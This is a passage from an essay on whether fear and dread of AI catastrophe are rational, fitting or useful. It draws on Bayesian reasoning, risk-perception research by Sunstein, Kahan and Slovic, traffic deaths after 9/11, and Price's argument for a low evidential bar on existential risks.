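|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 5% |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 9.5% |
| 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 2.6% |

In the second row, the odds become 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2 ÷ 21, or about 9.5%. A horror film about robots belongs in the first row, because studios would make it in either case. A safety researcher who has always written drily and suddenly sounds terrified might belong in the second. The third row could apply if people with good arguments tended to write plainly and people without them relied on images of monsters.

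A reader who should raise an estimate after seeing a frame should also lower it after looking for the frame and not finding it. In the second row, a reader who looked for frightening messages and found none should lower the estimate from 5% to about 2.9%. Someone who worries more after every alarming headline, but never worries less after a month without one, is not treating headlines as evidence.

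Repetition can mislead people too. Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a 5% estimate to about 98%, but ten copies of one such warning should raise it only to 9.5%. Someone who sees the same picture of a shoggoth ten times may feel that the case has grown stronger each time.

A related check is to imagine the frightening experience in advance. As Carlsmith points out, people who reason well should never think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will later double. Suppose someone now puts the risk at 5% but is sure that a vivid film about AI takeover would make them say 10%. They should raise their estimate now if the film would remind them of something they know but are neglecting, and plan to ignore its effect if it would only frighten them.

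### Greater concern at the same probability

Someone can also reasonably become more concerned after reading a frightening description without changing how likely they think the outcome is. A reader may give "loss of control" a 5% chance while vaguely picturing a few days of broken websites. If a story makes them realise that it could mean everyone's death, they should be much more worried, even though their estimate is still 5%.

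It also matters whether people could undo the harm. Suppose a government is deciding whether to hand some of its work to an AI system for ten years. There is a 90% chance that the system produces benefits worth 100 a year and a 10% chance that it causes harm worth 1,000 a year:

- If officials can switch off a harmful system after one year, the expected result is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 = **+800**.
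- If they can't switch it off, the expected result is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 = **−100**.

The chance of a bad system is 10% under both plans, but only the reversible one is worth trying. An official who felt no more uneasy about the irreversible plan would be missing something important. A large increase in concern at a fixed probability may just reflect a better grasp of the outcome, although experiments on probability neglect can make any insensitivity to probability look like a mistake.

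### Should regulators listen to dread?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that public fear often leads to bad regulation, because frightened people demand expensive protection against small dangers and neglect larger ones. He said independent experts should weigh the costs and benefits. He doubted that officials could calm people by explaining that a risk was unlikely, since discussing it can increase concern, and he advised them to change the subject.

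Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, objected that Sunstein had overlooked how people's cultural values affect what they see as dangerous. They thought these values also helped explain why experts disagree. Sunstein's proposal is especially hard to apply to AI. Experts give very different probabilities, some of them work for the companies that a regulator would restrict, and there is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate the costs. A government that delegated the decision to experts would still have to choose which ones to trust.

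Slovic has a higher opinion of the public's judgment. He argued in 1987 that ordinary people's idea of risk is richer than experts' because it includes things that death counts omit, such as whether people chose the risk and whether it threatens future generations. If rock climbing and a leaking factory each kill 100 people a year, someone can dread the factory more without being mistaken about the number of deaths. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) add that officials who are genuinely committed to democracy may not simply dismiss such judgments as products of limited rationality.

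Consent matters for AI, since most people have had no say in whether companies build superintelligence. But a rating can combine values with confusion, and a regulator can't tell them apart. The German public rated the destruction of humanity as less bad than AI supervising their private lives. Writing that ranking into law as one of the public's values would be strange. Regulators would do better to ask people directly about consent and fairness, and to estimate probabilities separately.

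Kahan (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, argues that people use emotion to perceive which attitude to a risk expresses their values. Kahan draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who describes emotions as "judgments of value". Grief, for instance, is an accurate response to the death of someone you valued.

Kahan and colleagues tested whether people use feeling as a substitute for information. They asked about nanotechnology, which about 80% of their subjects had heard little or nothing about. If so, feeling should matter less to people who know more. Instead, feelings about nanotechnology had more influence on judgments of its risks among people who already knew something about it and among people who received information during the study.

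Kahan accepts that one study can't settle the matter. People who know more about a technology may simply have firmer likes and dislikes, which would make their answers more consistent whether or not their feelings were a good guide to their values.

Kahan also argues that people with different values take different lessons from the same vivid event. After a school shooting, egalitarians may focus on the dead children and worry more about guns, while individualists may focus on the staff who could not carry guns to stop the killer and worry more about gun control. Something similar could have happened with AI in 2026, when liberals and conservatives moved further apart on how dangerous it was despite living through the same incidents.

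Whether an AI system will resist being switched off doesn't depend on anyone's values. If an egalitarian and an individualist give opposite answers, one of them is wrong, even if both answers express their values. Values can also be hard to read from emotions. Stocker points out in *Some Questions About Emotions and Risk Evaluation* that the social values emotions express are usually available "only in outline". Someone's dread of AI might express a commitment to human freedom without showing whether they want a ban, a treaty or public ownership.

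Kahan doesn't think the law should defer to every emotion, either. Some patients are terrified of catching HIV from a surgeon while calmly accepting much larger surgical risks. Their fear may express disapproval of people they associate with AIDS, and Kahan thinks the values behind that disapproval are open to moral criticism.

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, holds that emotions can reveal moral features of a risk that calculation misses. An engineer adding up expected deaths might not notice that the people in danger never agreed to the risk, while someone who feels indignant on their behalf would. But emotions can also seem to reveal moral features that are not there. Many people once felt revulsion at interracial marriage and mistook the feeling for moral insight.

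Roeser can reply that reasoning is fallible too, and that people often need a feeling to make them ask the moral question. This reply seems right when the question is whether imposing a risk is acceptable. It doesn't help much in estimating how large the risk is, because a company could treat the public outrageously while building something harmless.

### Fitting, useful and morally good

In 2000, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson described what they called the moralistic fallacy, the mistake of concluding that an emotion misrepresents its object because it would be wrong to feel it. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist or sexist joke. It may be wrong to laugh, but that doesn't prove the joke isn't funny.

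There are three separate questions to ask about an emotion:

- Is it fitting? Fear is fitting if its object really is dangerous.
- Is it useful? A hiker who meets a bear is right to think it dangerous, but fear may make them run, which could provoke it to attack.
- Is it morally good? Someone who feels pleased at a rival's misfortune may enjoy the feeling and still be wrong to have it.

Debates about AI often confuse whether dread is useful with whether it is warranted. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the danger is small. A campaigner would make the reverse mistake by arguing that people should see AI as terrifying because nothing else will produce a treaty.

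Yao argues that some moral criticism of emotions avoids the fallacy. Racial contempt may be an example. It presents a person as worth less than others, and the reason this is immoral is also a reason to think it false. Complaints that fear of AI is unhelpful or helps companies raise money are different because they have no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

An emotion can fail to fit in kind or in intensity. Anger at the weather is the wrong kind of response, while fury about a late bus is the right kind but too strong. Fear, dread and horror are different kinds of response to AI, so whether each one fits is a separate question.

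Fear is the right kind of emotion to have about AI if AI is a real danger, even if the harm never happens. Someone who survives a game of Russian roulette was right to be afraid. Fear also involves seeing a danger as near, so it fits a criminal's use of AI this week better than a takeover in 2090. Someone with a sound forecast of a takeover within three years could reasonably fear it now.

The right intensity of fear depends on whom the person is afraid for. A 5% chance of extinction spread evenly over 50 years is about 0.1% a year, which is roughly the yearly chance of death that many young adults already face. Mild fear would be enough for those who are afraid only for themselves. But a 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths, and nobody can feel fear in proportion to that.

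Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, found that fear stopped rising once a risk would kill around 100 people. They propose that people are most sensitive to losses about the size of their social circle. If fear ought to grow with expected deaths, which is debatable, nearly everyone who accepts a 5% chance of extinction fears it too little. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight people, and lying awake every night would be excessive by the same standard.

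Dread is a fitting response to a danger only if the danger is hard to escape. An individual can do little to prevent an AI takeover, so dread may fit their own position fairly well. It fits humanity's position less well if governments could still stop companies from building AI capable of a takeover. Two people who agree that the chance of a takeover is 20% could disagree about whether dread is fitting because only one of them thinks a treaty is possible.

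Horror requires both a threat and something that violates familiar categories. The shoggoth has tentacles and too many eyes, but a language model has neither, so the revulsion the drawing provokes doesn't fit the software. Shock at a machine that talks fluently but may not be conscious, or at institutions that no human controls, is easier to justify. Everyone's death would deserve horror of almost any intensity, but that horror is at an outcome and doesn't make a chatbot on someone's phone horrifying.

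A feeling can also be fitting by luck. Even if the debunking argument shows that someone had no good grounds for their dread, we still need evidence about AI to tell whether the dread fits.

### The roads after September 11

*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) gives the standard example of harmful dread. Americans flew less after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Gigerenzer argued that some of them drove instead, which is much more dangerous. In the 12 months after the attacks, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than the average for the previous five years, after a small correction for the trend. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is about 1,595 deaths, or six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

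Critics doubt that dread caused all these deaths. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* asks whether Gigerenzer, in earlier work on the same question, committed the ecological fallacy of drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National figures can't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown.

*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes another challenge, from Su and colleagues, who found that driving grew by about as much as usual in late 2001 and that deaths rose significantly only in the Northeast, where stress might have made people drive badly. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer then compared individual states and found that driving had increased by 27.2 miles a month per inhabitant, compared with 9.9 in earlier years. Deaths rose most in the states where driving rose most, rather than in those nearest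 to New York. This makes a switch to driving more plausible, though the exact number of deaths remains uncertain.

Other attacks had different results. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, people took fewer trains, but road traffic and fatal crashes also fell. After the 2005 bombings in London, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer underground journeys than expected and 10.6% more cycling. There were 214 more cycling casualties than expected in the second half of the year, but no increase in car casualties. The harm from dread seems to depend on what people switch to when they avoid the thing they dread.

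Acting on a fear of AI can also cause harm. A patient who refuses to let an accurate AI system read a scan may get a worse diagnosis. A government that stops careful developers could leave the field to careless ones, unless it can restrict them too. But neither example shows that the fear was unfitting. In the autumn of 2001, nobody knew whether more hijackings would follow, so some fear of flying may have been fitting even for a traveller who would have been safer on the plane.

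### Are deaths worse when they come all at once?

People tend to dread an event that kills 100 people at once more than one that kills ten people a year for ten years. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, argue that this isn't a bias. They imagine a population of 40, with ten children, ten young adults and 20 older people. At each step everyone moves up an age group, the oldest die, and each young adult has one child. A disaster then kills five young adults at once, or a disease kills one at each step for five steps:

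| Step | Population after the disaster | Population during the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 35 | 39 |
| 2 | 30 | 37 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 |
| 4 | 30 | 33 |
| 5 | 30 | 31 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 |

Both populations end at 30, partly because the victims have no children. But the population hit by the disaster is smaller before then, and the gaps add up to 20. Bodemer and colleagues found the same general pattern in most of their simulations, including ones based on the US population, especially when the victims were young.

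The example has a serious weakness. The disaster kills all its victims at step 1, while the average victim of the disease dies at step 3. If the disaster also struck at step 3, the population would be 40, 40, 35, 30, 30 and 30 over the six steps. The total would be 205, the same as for the disease. The difference in the table therefore arises because the disaster's victims die earlier, not because they die together.

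McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, give a better reason why deaths that happen together might be worse than separate ones. Suppose two families would double in size every generation if nobody died young. In one, each person has a separate 45% chance of dying young, so the family grows by about 10% a generation. In the other, a catastrophe kills 90% of the family every second generation. The average death rate is still 45%, but the family doubles and then shrinks to a fifth of its size, which leaves it 60% smaller after two generations.

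Natural selection should therefore favour genes that make people especially wary of shared catastrophes. McNamara and colleagues calculate how much more such deaths count than separate ones, if a catastrophe kills a proportion p of the people who carry a gene:

extra weight = −ln(1 − p) ÷ p

The weight is 1.005 when p is 1%, about 1.5 when p is 60%, and about 4.7 when p is 99%. As p approaches 100%, the weight grows without limit, because a family that has lost everyone can't recover.

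This is a reason to treat extinction as special, but it doesn't justify everyday dread of mass death. A plane crash kills a tiny share of most passengers' relatives, so the extra weight is close to nothing. McNamara and colleagues say that avoiding planes usually makes no evolutionary sense today. People also don't have to value whatever helps genes spread. The better reason to treat extinction as special is that nobody would be left to rebuild or learn from the mistake.

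### How low should the bar be?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

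Price suggests a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone: the accident rate of commercial aviation, which is about one serious accident in ten million flights. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss the danger from AI, even experts, carry a heavy burden of proof, and thinks the *Nature* editorial came nowhere near meeting it.

One objection is that this rewards alarm. A campaigner who says a technology will kill everyone has to show only a very small chance of it, far less than if they had said it would kill thousands. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money. If people give in, the stranger can always get more by making the threat bigger.

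Price replies that people have to rely on experts to sort serious warnings from silly ones, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. This is a good answer for AI, even if dread has inflated those probabilities. If the true chance were 0.5% and fear had raised their estimate to 5%, the true chance would still be 50,000 times the aviation limit.

Taking a danger seriously doesn't have to mean banning the technology. Suppose either an investigation or a ban would prevent a possible catastrophe that would kill everyone. The investigation uses money that could have saved 80 lives, and the ban delays medicines that would have saved eight million. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the investigation is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 100 million, but the ban is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1 in 1,000. Price's argument makes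 a strong case for investigating, but a case for a ban needs much better evidence about the probability.

### The ethics of frightening people

Frightening people is manipulative when the speaker tries to make them more afraid than the speaker thinks the facts justify. A doctor who shows a smoker a scan of damaged lungs may cause fear just by telling the truth, which isn't manipulative.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can show an audience what it would be like and also state the 5%. If they leave out the number because it would weaken the effect, they are relying on the audience to misunderstand. The invented story about the smiling AI would also be dishonest as a warning, because nobody has grounds to predict that a system will look out of every screen in the city, and readers may not know which details the writer made up.

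Fear can also harm the people who feel it. In Valentine's comparison, people in a burning house need to be alarmed because they have to get out immediately. People in a house sinking into quicksand over decades are in just as much danger, but decades of alarm would exhaust them. Valentine also describes people in AI safety circles who became deceitful or decided that the ends justified the means, and thinks that terror makes it easier to lose track of morality. This is one insider's impression, but it gives campaigners a reason to watch how fear affects their own conduct.

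Telling people what they can do is kinder than leaving them frightened, and research on fear appeals suggests it may also be more persuasive. This matters most when the audience has little power, such as twelve-year-olds, who can't vote or propose laws.

The same standards apply to reassurance. An official who changes the subject so that people will forget a danger is managing their feelings without giving them reasons. If the official thinks the danger is tiny, explaining why would be more respectful, even if that might make people more anxious.

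Kahan recommends presenting risks in ways that affirm an audience's values. For example, people who distrust environmental regulation became more willing to accept evidence about climate change when nuclear power was among the proposed solutions. A speaker on AI might similarly talk about corporate power to one audience and national security to another. This approach is honest if the speaker believes both concerns are real and would be happy for each audience to hear the other talk.
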